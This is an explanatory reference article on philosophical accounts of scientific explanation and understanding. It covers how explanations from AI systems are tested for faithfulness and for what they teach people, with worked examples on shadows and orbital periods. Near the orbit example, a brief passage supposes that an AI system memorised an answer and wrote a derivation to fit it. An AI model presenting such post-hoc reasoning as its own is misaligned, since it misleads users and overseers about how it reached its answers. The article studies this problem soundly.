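# Forms of scientific explanation from AI systems and tests of whether they help people understand

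## What scientific explanation and understanding are

A scientific explanation is an account of why or how something happens. Scientific understanding is the ability to use such an explanation to answer new questions about the phenomenon, rather than just repeat it. Philosophers of science have argued about explanation since the 1940s, and artificial intelligence (AI) has made the argument practical. AI systems now forecast the weather, predict the structures of proteins and write mathematical proofs, and the people who receive these results often cannot say why they hold. They then need an explanation, which might be a description of a mechanism, an equation, a picture, a rule or some examples. Researchers can test whether the explanation helped.

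*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that science has to preserve the human capacity to understand even if AI systems become better than people at producing reliable knowledge. One practical reason is that people need a check on an AI system's reliability that does not depend entirely on that system. For now, this means people who can explain a claim, challenge it and, if necessary, reject it.

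### Accounts of explanation

*From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) starts with a working definition of a scientific explanation as an answer to a question of the form "Why is it the case that...?" For example, "because a rock hit it" explains why a window shattered. Philosophers disagree about what makes such an answer explanatory.

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave the first detailed account of scientific explanation in 1948. On their view, we explain an event by deriving a statement of it from general laws and particular conditions. The laws and conditions must all be true, and a law must be general, so a summary of finitely many cases does not count. Hempel later added a version for statistical laws, in which the laws and conditions make the event highly probable instead of certain.

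A flagpole shows the problem with this. Suppose the pole is 15 feet tall and the sun is about 37 degrees above the horizon, an angle whose tangent is 0.75. Because light travels in straight lines, the shadow's length is the height divided by the tangent, or 15 / 0.75 = 20 feet. This seems to explain the shadow's length well. But the same equation gives the height from the shadow, 20 × 0.75 = 15 feet, and this derivation also has true premises, a law and valid logic. Nobody thinks the shadow's length explains the pole's height, even though each can be derived from the other. A derivation can also include irrelevant premises. Salt under a magic spell dissolves in water, as all salt does, so one can derive that a sample dissolved from the premise that it was under a spell and in water, although the spell had nothing to do with it.

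In 1984, Wesley Salmon proposed causation as the remedy. He held that explaining an event means showing how it fits into a web of causal processes, which he identified by their ability to carry a mark. If someone dents a moving car, the dent travels with it. If someone paints the patch of wall where a moving shadow falls, the shadow moves on without the paint. The pole produces the shadow by blocking light, but the shadow has no effect on the pole. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver (2000) developed the related idea that explaining a phenomenon means describing its mechanism, the entities and activities that regularly bring it about.

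James Woodward (2003) tied explanation to intervention. He held that one thing explains another if changing the first, and nothing else that matters, would change the second. Sawing five feet off the pole shortens the shadow to a little over 13 feet, but shortening the shadow by banking up the ground where it falls doesn't change the pole's height. On this account, a good explanation lets people answer questions about what would happen if some condition were different (what-if questions).

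Philip Kitcher (1989) argued instead that an argument counts as an explanation when it belongs to a set that covers many phenomena with few patterns of argument. For example, the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, apply to the weather and to quite different systems. A pattern that derived the heights of poles from their shadows would add nothing to the set, because poles in the dark also have heights, which need another explanation.

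None of these accounts has won general acceptance, but working scientists seem to use several types of explanation anyway. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) compared nine disciplines and found all the major types within theoretical physics alone. Besides a derivation, theoretical physicists usually want to know which causes and mechanisms it describes. They also keep using loose pictures, such as Hawking's account of black holes radiating through the creation of pairs of particles, because the pictures are fruitful and newcomers can follow them.

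### Understanding as an ability

Hempel thought understanding was a psychological by-product of explanation and of no concern to philosophy. He was partly right, because the feeling of understanding can mislead. J. D. Trout later warned that people have also had this feeling about "explanations" that explain very little. Many philosophers therefore set the feeling aside and assess understanding by what a person can do.

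Henk de Regt's theory, first developed with Dennis Dieks, is the most influential version. Scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the data and does not contradict itself. A theory is intelligible to them if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. For example, someone who finds the geometry of shadows intelligible knows at once that the shadow will lengthen towards evening. Intelligibility in this sense depends on the person as well as the theory. De Regt and colleagues note that some astrophysicists grasp a simulation by picturing the system as it evolves, while others need a mathematical derivation. If that holds generally, no single form of explanation will be best for everyone.

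Alison Hills (2016) broke understanding down further into specific abilities. A person who understands why *p* is the case, where *q* explains it, can follow someone else's explanation and give one in their own words. They can infer *p* from *q*, and supply *q* when told *p*. They can also do both for a similar but not identical case, and these last two abilities distinguish understanding from a good memory. De Regt's example is a student who answers "Why does global warming happen?" with "Because of the increase of CO2 in the atmosphere". The answer is correct, but the student may have no idea how CO2 causes warming, which a what-if question would probably reveal.

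Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, objects that having an ability is not enough for understanding. Good eyesight lets a person see more detail without understanding more, whereas a radiologist who has learned to find tumours in X-rays does understand more. This practical kind of understanding requires skills, which people learn and control, and Stuart denies that any current or near-future algorithm has it. The objection matters less for a trial of explanations given to people, because the trial is designed to find out whether they learned something. It matters more for claims about machines, because a test score does not show how the test-taker arrived at the answers.

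Gonzalez Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, accept this limit and propose to test people and machines in the same way. They treat understanding as the ability to perform certain tasks, at three levels: retrieving the relevant information, arranging it into an explanation, and inferring how things would be under different circumstances. These tests would form a Scientific Understanding Benchmark for humans, machine-learning models and humans working with a model. A student or a language model can pass the first level from memory, but the what-if questions at the third level are harder to answer that way unless the answers have already been published. The scheme can cover machines because de Regt's kind of understanding does not depend on subjective awareness, as it was described on the podcast Brain Inspired when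 he was interviewed there in November 2025. He and his colleagues were then still working on whether such a benchmark is possible.

De Jong and De Haro (2025), in *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment*, treat understanding of technology as an ability that comes in degrees. They too would assess it with what-if questions, and the degree they require depends on the person's role. A taxi driver understands a car well enough to drive it, but perhaps not to repair it.

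### Measures of understanding

Experiments on explanations mostly use five measures. Suppose an AI system predicts the lengths of shadows, and people have read an explanation of its predictions.

| Measure | What it asks of a person | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | To repeat what the explanation contained | Which two quantities decide the length of the shadow? |
| Forward simulation | To predict the AI system's output for new inputs | What length will the system give for a 30-foot pole at the same hour? |
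| What-if question | To say what would happen in the world if some condition changed | What happens to the shadow if somebody saws five feet off the pole? |
| Transfer test | To solve a different kind of problem, with the explanation taken away | How long is the shadow of a man who stands near a street lamp? |
| Perceived understanding | To rate one's own understanding | From 1 to 7, how well do you understand why the shadow has this length? |

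People can receive an explanation of a system without coming to understand it. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez discusses an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021), who asked participants to identify the factor that had decided a system's advice and then to predict its advice in new situations. Compared with participants who got no explanation, those who saw the system's rules did better at the first task but not the second. Those who saw only counterfactuals, statements of what would have changed the advice, did no better at either. If the experimenters had measured only the first task, the rules would have looked like a success. Many researchers do not test explanations on people at all. Páez also cites a survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, only 36 of which included a user study.

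### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Forward simulation and what-if questions have the same answers when the AI system is right. When it is wrong, a person who understands shadows will fail to predict its output, and a person who understands only the system will be wrong about the shadow. Räz draws the corresponding distinction between understanding *of* a model and understanding *with* a model.

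An explanation can be faithful to a model without being true about the world, as the flagpole example shows. Suppose a neural network learns to estimate the heights of poles from photographs of their shadows. "It gave 15 feet because the shadow was 20 feet long" may perfectly explain the network's output, but as an explanation of the pole's height it is the same mistake that discredited Hempel and Oppenheim's account.

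Philosophers disagree about whether a model can help people understand its subject when nobody understands the model itself. An example is a deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple calculations. People call such networks opaque because researchers can inspect the numbers without knowing what they mean.

Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that what limits scientists' understanding is "link uncertainty", a shortage of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity. When that evidence is good, people can learn about the phenomenon from a complex model even if they cannot follow how it works. Perhaps the best support for her view comes from climate science. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger (2020) studied a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, trained on monthly changes in the Earth's surface temperature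 and the influences that drive them. The model reproduced the observed warming only when its inputs included the human influence, so people could learn something about the cause without examining the model's inner workings.

Florian Boge (2022) is less hopeful. He argues that a network's variables and parameters have no content about the system it predicts, and that scientists could gain understanding only if they knew what the network represents and could map this onto underlying mechanisms. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object that Sullivan leaves out explanations of how something actually came about, as opposed to how it might have. One of her examples is Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from health records. Even if its prediction for a patient is right, the doctor will still not know why this patient is ill.

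Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* gives the most careful version of the sceptical case. Beisbart considers a weather-forecasting network and writes its forecast as an argument: the measured quantities start with the values *x*; their later values are *f*(*x*), where *f* is the function the network computes; so the later values will be *y*. The argument is valid, but *f* is not a known law and does not identify a cause or mechanism. An ordinary weather simulation is also too long for anyone to follow by hand, but scientists know it contains an explanation because its programmers put the Navier–Stokes equations into it. The network may contain an explanation too, but scientists do not know that it does. People who cannot state an explanation have no grounds for accepting it and can infer nothing from it.

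In an apparent counterexample, Lemos and colleagues (2023) recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on observations of the solar system, but they had built Newton's second and third laws into the set-up. Beisbart calls the result "explanation in, explanation out". He does accept that the climate study identified a partial cause. But that study's method works only if changing one input doesn't change the other causes, which researchers must already have reason to believe. It also identifies one causal factor without the mechanism behind it.

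Páez would rather stop using the word "explanation" for neural networks, because a list of a network's weights states particular facts without the generality of a law, and the numbers that pass between its layers are not physical causes in Salmon's sense. He recommends surrogate models, which are simpler models, such as small decision trees, that behave approximately like the network. They are false in detail but may still be true enough for people to work with, and he counts using them successfully as understanding. His proposal is mainly about understanding AI systems, so it does not settle Sullivan's question about the world.

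Beisbart says the dispute is partly over words, because a network can help scientists find an explanation without providing one. There is still a real disagreement about whether people may rely on the network when their understanding is judged. A scientist can answer what-if questions by running the network on altered inputs. Beisbart replies that the understanding then belongs to the scientist and the computer together, whereas Gonzalez Barman and colleagues are willing to test the two together. A transfer test taken without access to the explanation applies the stricter standard. This seems right for finding out whether an explanation taught people anything, but less obviously right for a laboratory where scientists can always use the computer.

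### Three roles for AI

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) sorts the possible contributions of AI and other advanced computation by who does the understanding. It draws on the literature and accounts from dozens of scientists, and uses de Regt and Dieks's criterion that a person has understood a new idea when they can apply it elsewhere without a full computation.

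In the first role, the computer is an instrument, a "computational microscope" for things that experiments cannot reach. Simulations of the virus that causes COVID-19, for example, revealed new functions of the sugar molecules on its spike protein, and biologists then used this insight to think about other systems. In the second role, it is a source of inspiration. Researchers computing how ammonia behaves under high pressure expected a dense phase of NH₃ but found a stable crystal with alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. They recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, familiar from acid-base chemistry, and chemists can now apply the principle without running a simulation. In both roles, people turn the output into understanding.

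The third role is an agent that understands for itself. Krenn and colleagues found no example in 2022, but they proposed a test. A teacher, human or machine, explains a scientific theory and its characteristic consequences to a human student. A referee then questions the teacher and student separately. If the referee cannot tell the quality of their explanations apart across a range of contexts, the teacher counts as having scientific understanding. The test therefore uses what the student has learned as evidence of whether a machine teacher understands. It does not assess whether the theory is true, so a machine that taught a false theory well could pass.

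## The forms of explanation and the faithfulness each must meet

Anyone who tests whether explanations teach people something also has to check that the explanations are correct, and how to check depends on the kind of explanation. A heatmap of the pixels that influenced a network's output and a proof of a theorem can both be wrong, but a method that finds errors in one won't find them in the other.

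### What an explanation must match

An explanation may have to be faithful to a model, to the world, to a source text or to a formal proof. Suppose a neural network has learned to use a planet's distance from the Sun to predict how long its orbit takes. An explanation can be faithful to what the network computes, true of the planets, or both. A plain-language version of an astronomy paper has to keep the paper's claims, scope and certainty. An ordinary prose explanation of a formal proof, in which a computer can check every step, has to follow the same argument as the proof.

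An explanation can match one of these without matching another. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) discusses symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation that fits a set of data. Some researchers use a deep network to compress the data and then search for the equation. The equation may capture the physical system's causal structure but not the network's. It shows that the network can reproduce the physical relationship, but it is no evidence that the network uses the equation.

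As in the climate study, people may learn about the world from a model without knowing how it works. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, give an example from particle physics, where researchers trained networks to pick out a signal from background data. In one study, adding quantities inferred from physical laws to the training data barely improved performance. In another, statistically removing the information about such quantities ruined performance. The networks had evidently learned this information without being given it directly. The studies did not show how, which would matter to an engineer repairing a network but perhaps not to a physicist who wants to know what distinguishes the signal.

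An explanation can be faithful to a source or a proof and still be wrong about the world. An accurate summary of a mistaken paper, for example, repeats the mistake. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, similarly notes that formal checking can establish that a new concept is consistent with the stated premises, but not that it corresponds to a real regularity in nature. Scientists who run simulations therefore separate verification, which checks whether the computer solves the equations correctly, from validation, which compares the results with independent observations to check whether the equations were the right ones.

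### Eight forms of explanation

There is no standard list of the forms in which people receive explanations of scientific results. The eight forms in this table are this reference's own classification.

| Form | Question it answers | What it may leave out | What it must be faithful to | How people check it | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic account | What produces this, and how? | Parts that make no difference to the result | The world, or the model if it describes the model's workings | Intervene on a part; test predictions under new conditions | It is a plausible story with a wrong or missing step |
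| Equation | How does one quantity change with another? | The cause | The world, or the model if it stands in for one | Compare it with data that played no part in finding it | It fits the old data and fails outside their range |
| Proof or derivation | Why must this hold, given the premises? | Routine steps | The formal proof, if there is one; the world, if the premises describe it | Check each step by program or by hand; test the premises by experiment | A step has a gap, or a premise is false |
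| Visualisation | What is the pattern, and where is it? | Exact values; quantities that are not on the axes | The world for a plot of data; the model for a heatmap | Redraw it from the data; alter the highlighted parts and see whether the output changes | The scale, colours or method create a pattern that isn't there |
| Simplification | What does this result mean in words I know? | Technical detail | The source text | Compare the two texts claim by claim | It drops a limit or turns a possibility into a certainty |
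| Rule | What should I expect or do in this case? | The reason | The world, or the model it imitates | Count how often it is right on new cases | People follow it where it no longer applies |
| Teaching by example | What do cases like this have in common? | Any statement of the pattern | The world, or the model's concept | Check the examples; test learners on new cases | Learners pick up an accidental common feature |
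| Written reasoning | How did the system reach this answer? | Calculations that had no effect on the answer | The model; also the world, if people will use it to understand the phenomenon | Change or delete steps and see whether the answer changes | The steps justify the answer but did not produce it |

Published schemes mostly sort explanations by what they claim. King lists five kinds of hypothesis. A descriptive hypothesis summarises an observed regularity, and a predictive one forecasts outcomes not yet observed. A causal hypothesis specifies what an intervention would do, a mechanistic one identifies the entities and processes behind the effect, and a unifying one connects previously separate laws or fields. The table sorts explanations by what the reader receives, so the same kind of hypothesis can take several forms. A mechanistic hypothesis, for example, can reach a reader as a paragraph,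 an equation or an animation. King's list does not include simplifications or sets of examples, which are ways of conveying a hypothesis.

King distinguishes two kinds of equation that the table groups in one row. Phenomenological equations summarise a regularity without explaining it, as Kepler's laws of planetary motion did, while mechanistic equations connect the regularity to causes, as Newton's mechanics later did for Kepler's laws.

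Magnifico and Barbu (2025), in *Emerging categories in scientific explanations*, built another scheme from what scientists write. They collected 340 explanatory sentences, mainly from papers in biotechnology and biophysics, and found six categories: causation, mechanistic causation, contrast, correlation, function and practical choice. The 120 people who then classified the sentences often disagreed about whether a sentence gave a mechanism or only a cause. Agreement reached 0.667, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, only after Magnifico and Barbu merged the six categories into three. A trial that compares forms of explanation should probably define them by visible features, such as the presence of an equation, because readers do not reliably recognise a mechanism.

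Another scheme, Overton's, which *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) summarises, arranges the things science explains into five levels: theories, models, kinds, entities and data. An explanation that connects two levels must refer to all the levels between them. An explanation of Jupiter's measured orbital period, for example, would start with the theory of gravitation and go through a model of an orbit, the kind "planet" and Jupiter itself to reach the measurement. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, has a rubric for grading explanations of neural networks on virtues such as giving a complete causal account or unifying diverse observations. Similar grades could apply to any row of the table.

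### Why distant planets take longer to orbit

Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, but it takes almost 12 years to complete an orbit. Its longer path accounts for only 5.2 of those years. Most of the eight forms can explain the rest. To see how much a reader learns from each, we can ask how long a planet would take to orbit at the same distance if the Sun had twice its mass. Its period would fall by a factor of √2, so the Earth's year would last about 258 days.

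The question needs the condition "at the same distance". If the Sun's mass suddenly doubled, the Earth would be moving too slowly to stay in its circular orbit and would fall into an ellipse that took about 141 days. Without the condition, a person who understood the physics well could give either answer.

The mechanism is gravity, which bends a planet's path towards the Sun and weakens with distance. At four times the distance, the pull is one-sixteenth as strong. A planet there has to move more slowly to stay in a circular orbit, since at a higher speed it would swing outwards. Distant planets therefore travel further and more slowly, so their periods are longer. Someone who follows this account can work out that a heavier Sun would pull harder, so the planet would need to move faster and its period would be shorter, but they cannot work out by how much.

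The derivation supplies the number. Let *M* be the Sun's mass, *a* the planet's distance, *T* its period and *G* the gravitational constant. The Sun's gravity gives the planet an acceleration of *GM*/*a*². A planet in a circular orbit travels 2π*a* in time *T*, so its speed is 2π*a*/*T*. Its acceleration towards the centre is its speed squared divided by *a*, which is 4π²*a*/*T*². Gravity provides this acceleration, so the two expressions are equal:

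*GM*/*a*² = 4π²*a*/*T*²

Rearranging gives

*T*² = 4π²*a*³/*GM*

Doubling *M* halves *T*², which divides *T* by √2. A reader can also use the derivation to answer other questions. For example, the planet's own mass does not appear in it, so a heavier planet at the same distance would take the same time to orbit.

How much a reader learns from an equation alone depends on the equation. Kepler's version is *T*² = *a*³, with the period *T* in years and the distance *a* in multiples of the Earth's. It correctly gives 11.9 years for Jupiter, but it has no term for the Sun's mass, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the mass doesn't matter. Newton's version includes the mass, but a reader can substitute values into it and get the right answer without knowing why the mass belongs there.

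The same equation gives the Sun's mass from a planet's distance and period. Astronomers calculate the masses of stars this way, but, as in the flagpole problem, a planet's orbit does not explain why its star has the mass it has. *DN-Hypo-Pipeline* (2026) describes a workflow for generating hypotheses with language models and addresses a related weakness. Its criterion for an explanatory law cannot by itself exclude accidental correlations, so the workflow admits only laws that belong to the causal processes that formed the phenomenon.

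One can plot the relationship by taking logarithms of both sides, which gives log *T* = (3/2) log *a* plus a constant. On logarithmic axes, the planets lie on a straight line with a slope of 3/2. A viewer sees at once that they all follow one pattern, and can read off the period of an imaginary planet at any distance. The constant includes the Sun's mass, so a viewer cannot answer the what-if question from the plot unless the designer adds a second line for a star of twice the mass. That line would be parallel to the first and lower by log √2, or about 0.15.

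A good simplification might be "A planet four times as far out has four times as far to go and moves at half the speed, so it takes eight times as long." A bad one would be "Distant planets take longer because they have further to go." The bad version is true, but it implies that a planet four times as far out takes four times as long. An editor who checked only whether each statement was true would miss this, but could find it by comparing the sentence with its source or asking readers to calculate a period. Neither version mentions the Sun's mass, though adding "because the Sun's pull is weaker there" to the good one would let readers work out whether a more massive Sun would lengthen or shorten the period.

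Stated as a rule, the result is "cube the distance and take the square root". This works for every planet of the Sun but fails, without any sign of error, for planets of heavier or lighter stars. Boge and Mosig give a similar example from medicine. James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured scurvy, and the British navy introduced a daily ration in 1797. Then people boiled the juice to preserve it, stored it in copper or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, and the remedy sometimes failed. Nobody could explain the failures for more than a century, until chemists identified vitamin C as the active ingredient.

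What people can learn from examples depends on what varies among them. A learner who has seen the distances and periods of the Earth, Jupiter and Saturn may be able to estimate the period of Uranus from its distance, but these planets all orbit the Sun, so they don't show how the mass of the central body affects the period. Adding two moons that orbit different planets would help show this. Our Moon is about 384,000 kilometres from the Earth and takes 27 days to go round. Io is slightly further from Jupiter, at 422,000 kilometres, but takes less than two days, because Jupiter has 318 times the Earth's mass.

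Finally, an AI system could answer the what-if question and present the derivation as its reasoning. A student could learn as much from this as from a textbook. But the system may have memorized the factor of √2 during training and written the steps to fit it. The derivation would still be true of planets, but it would mislead anyone who took it as evidence that the system could solve an unfamiliar problem.

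### Checks on faithfulness

Researchers might propose that the network for predicting orbital periods computes the square root of the distance cubed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two ways for this explanation to be right. It has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the numbers the network computes at each layer. If the network had memorised the planets' periods and estimated the values between them, its outputs could closely match the equation's at familiar distances. The equation would then have behavioural faithfulness over that range without explanatory faithfulness, and its outputs would probably differ from the network's beyond Neptune.

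Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, sets out tests for a simpler explanatory model *e* that stands in for an opaque model *b*. Her "map" rule requires *b*(*x*) = *e*(*x*) for every input *x*, which is a strict form of behavioural faithfulness. Her "elimination" rule requires that removing any group *Y* of the inputs the explanation treats as irrelevant from the full set *X* leaves the opaque model's output unchanged, so that *b*(*X* − *Y*) = *b*(*X*). For example, an explanation might treat a planet's colour as irrelevant when the network uses it. If colour and distance always went together in the data, the explanatory model could still pass the map test, but it would fail elimination. Either rule can be loosened so that it need only hold with a probability above some threshold.

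Popular methods do not meet the strict versions. LIME and SHAP score how much each input contributed to an output. LIME does this by fitting a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour near that input. Sullivan cites a 2019 comparison in which the best method came close to 85 per cent agreement with the opaque model and LIME often did worse. Other researchers constructed cases in which LIME and SHAP hid the most important input. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested elimination directly.

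Researchers also usually have no known correct explanation to compare against, which Schuster and Boge call the ground-truth problem. They recommend checking first that a single method gives consistent explanations of related cases, and then that different methods agree. Disagreement is a useful warning, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that explanations can differ even when the data and the model stay the same. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the methods may give the same wrong explanation.

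To test explanations of mechanisms in the world, researchers can build a known mechanism into the data. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) combined mechanisms from papers in 14 fields with real datasets containing 17.98 million records, so the researchers knew the mechanism but the data stayed as untidy as real observations. AI agents analysed the data and proposed mechanisms in their own words. The researchers judged each proposal by its consequences under conditions withheld from the agents, and found a substantial gap between the proposals and the true mechanisms. This method resembles a what-if test, and it avoids rewarding an account just because it reads well.

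### Permitted falsehoods

The derivation of the orbital period contains several falsehoods. Real orbits are ellipses, the planets pull on one another, and the Sun moves too. If the Sun's movement is taken into account, the period also depends on the planet's mass *m*, and *M* in the formula becomes *M* + *m*. Ignoring *m* is harmless for Jupiter, which has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, because including it shortens the period by only 0.05 per cent, or two days in 12 years. The same omission is serious for two stars of equal mass that orbit each other, because it makes the period wrong by a factor of √2.

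Philosophers call a deliberate distortion of this kind an idealisation. Catherine Elgin holds that some idealisations help make understanding possible. In *True Enough* (2004), she calls them "felicitous falsehoods", which diverge from the facts but give people access to features they share with the facts. A review of her later book of the same name, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives the example of astronomers who treat planets as points with no size. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin adds that scientists ought to neglect some features, because too much information hides the pattern. The slope of 3/2 would be hard to find in a complete record of the planets' movements, which would contain every small disturbance.

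Michael Strevens, whose view Sullivan uses in *SIDEs*, holds that an explanation may distort only the factors that make no difference to the result. For example, the ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas on the false assumption that its particles do not interact. At low pressure and high temperature, the interactions hardly affect the relationship, and physicists can confirm this by adding increasingly accurate terms and checking that their contributions vanish. At high pressure, the interactions do matter and physicists need another equation. Potochnik is more permissive in *Idealization and Many Aims*, holding that distorting even a factor that makes a difference can promote understanding if the factor is unimportant to the researchers' immediate interests. Jupiter and Saturn measurably alter each other's orbits, but someone who wants to know why outer planets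 are slower can assume that they don't.

Philosophers who put truth first reply that the falsehoods contribute less to understanding than is claimed. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019) argue in *Idealizations and Understanding* that the false parts of an explanation are merely convenient and only the true parts have epistemic value (value for knowledge). For example, people learn from the ideal gas law that particle interactions are irrelevant under certain conditions. This is true, and physicists can derive it without the false assumption. Nawar (2019) also defends the truth-centred view in *Veritism refuted?*, arguing that it has several plausible ways to deal with Elgin's cases.

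This dispute is mostly about why idealised explanations work, and it matters less for testing them. Both sides can accept that a falsehood becomes a defect when it leads people to wrong answers to the questions they need to answer. Treating the Earth as a point works for calculating the length of the year but not for explaining the tides, which arise because the Moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side.

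The dispute affects how much people should conclude from an AI model. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, compares machine-learning models with toy models, which are very simple and highly idealised. In Thomas Schelling's toy model of segregation, people on a chequerboard move when too few of their neighbours are like them, and the board ends up segregated even if their preference is weak. Moving costs nothing and there is no institutional racism, so the model doesn't resemble any real city. On a common interpretation, it shows how segregation could come about but not why any particular city is segregated. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation. On another interpretation, which Sullivan takes from James Nguyen, people can translate the inevitable segregation in the model into the weaker claim that real cities whose residents have such preferences are susceptible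 to segregation.

Sullivan applies this to a network that classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless. The network computes with pixel values from resized photographs, so it works quite unlike a disease or a dermatologist. A method that identifies the features behind its classifications could still support the claim that certain differences in pigmentation may indicate melanoma, but establishing that they do requires evidence from outside the model. An explanation that researchers extract from an AI model should therefore usually count as a how-possibly explanation until somebody has tested it.

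Cynthia Rudin takes a stricter view of explanations of AI systems themselves, arguing in 2019 that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong" and that people should stop using such models for high-stakes decisions. Will Fleisher replies in *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* that explanation methods are idealised models of the systems they explain, and that idealised models can give genuine understanding of things they misrepresent. Sullivan agrees in *SIDEs* that an explanation is not faulty just because it is false, but she does not think this excuses the existing methods. As a warning, she cites a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, it treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only five kilometres and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. This simplification put too much of the blame on farms, and the model's developers later removed it.

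Whether an idealised explanation works also depends on its audience. Sullivan argues that the ideal gas law succeeds mainly because its users know enough physics to recognise where the idealisations are. A person who receives an explanation of a refused loan generally doesn't know where the method behind it idealises. The London Underground map also distorts the tunnels it depicts. Most passengers can use it safely to change trains, but they may go wrong if they use it to decide whether to walk between two stations. An idealised explanation therefore needs some indication of what it is for.

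### The trade-off between abstraction and faithfulness

A complete list of a network's weights and calculations would be perfectly faithful to the network, and nobody could understand it. As an explanation leaves out more detail, it becomes easier to follow and less faithful. Schuster and Boge take their account of this trade-off from Anders Søgaard, who treats it as a problem of minimisation. If *D* is the discrepancy between the explanation and the model, and *S* is the size of the explanation, then the best explanation has the smallest value of

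*D* + *λS*

where *λ* is the weight given to brevity. An engineer looking for a fault needs a small *λ* and will put up with a long explanation. Someone deciding whether to trust a single prediction would usually prefer a larger *λ* and a shorter explanation.

King describes a similar balance for explanations of the world, the principle of minimum message length. It chooses the hypothesis *M* that gives the smallest total for

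*I*(*M*) + *I*(*E* | *M*)

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and the second is the number needed to state the evidence *E* once the hypothesis is known. Both are in bits, so they can be added without choosing a weight. For the planets, *T*² = *a*³ takes few bits to state and leaves only small errors to record. Adding a correction for Jupiter's mass lengthens the hypothesis, which is worthwhile only if the measurements are precise enough to show a discrepancy of two days.

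Short explanations are not always easy to follow, though. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't obviously give anyone more understanding. Newton's formula for the orbital period is much shorter than the sentence about path and speed, but most people find it harder. Length is therefore only a stand-in for how well a particular reader can follow an explanation, and experimenters have to test readers to measure that.

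The trade-off may also be milder than it looks. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, accept some loss of descriptive accuracy in return for simple mechanisms that hold generally. But they note that people can master a complex system, such as a nuclear reactor, through a series of steps that can each be explained, so a faithful explanation can be long without being incomprehensible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which neural networks generalise to new cases. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and their own project of explaining networks mechanistically depends on it.

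Current explanations tend to fall short in either faithfulness or clarity. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review identification, describes some explanations that reflect the model but risk seeming opaque or arbitrary to users, and others that users find helpful and persuasive but that have little to do with what the model did. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* warns that a convincing but poorly chosen explanation can lead people to follow a flawed output, while an overly complex one can make them distrust a good output. The convincing kind is harder for users to guard against because they usually see only the explanation, so they cannot tell whether it is clear because it omits unimportant detail or because it describes something simpler than what the model does.

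## Mechanistic accounts drawn from models of cells and genomes

A biological foundation model is a large neural network trained on huge collections of data about proteins, DNA or gene activity and then reused for many biological tasks. Some of these models make predictions that biologists cannot yet explain. Researchers examine their internals, hoping that training has encoded a biological mechanism there in a form people can understand.

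### How researchers look inside

Most of these models learn by predicting hidden parts of their training data. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a protein, which is a chain of amino acids. Developers hide a few amino acids, the network predicts them from the rest, and a training program adjusts the network to reduce its errors. In a single-cell model the units are genes, and the network learns from measurements of how active each gene is in millions of individual cells.

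The network represents each amino acid or gene as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an embedding. People can't read an embedding directly, because it encodes more concepts than it has numbers, and each number helps represent several concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that converts the embedding into a longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then has to rebuild the original from the few that aren't zero. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as a type of binding site.

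Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, did this for two single-cell models, scGPT and Geneformer. An embedding *x* in Geneformer has 1,152 numbers. With *μ* as the average embedding, the autoencoder computes 4,608 feature values:

*h* = *W*(*x* − *μ*) + *b*

It keeps the 32 largest values, sets the others to zero to get *h*′, and rebuilds the embedding as

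*x*′ = *Vh*′ + *μ*

Training adjusts *W*, *V* and *b* to minimise the squared difference between *x* and *x*′. The rebuilt embeddings accounted for 77 to 85 per cent of the variation in the originals, so the features miss some of the network's information.

The next step is to label the features. For each one, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most strongly and checked whether any gene group in five public databases contained unusually many of them. One feature responded to CDK1, CDC20 and other genes involved in cell division. About 52 per cent of Geneformer's features and 31 per cent of scGPT's matched at least one group. Language models can also write the labels. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features of one protein model. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse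 Autoencoders* (2026) warns against confusing a language model's skill at writing descriptions with whether a feature has a clear meaning. Its method uses each label to make a prediction that could prove false.

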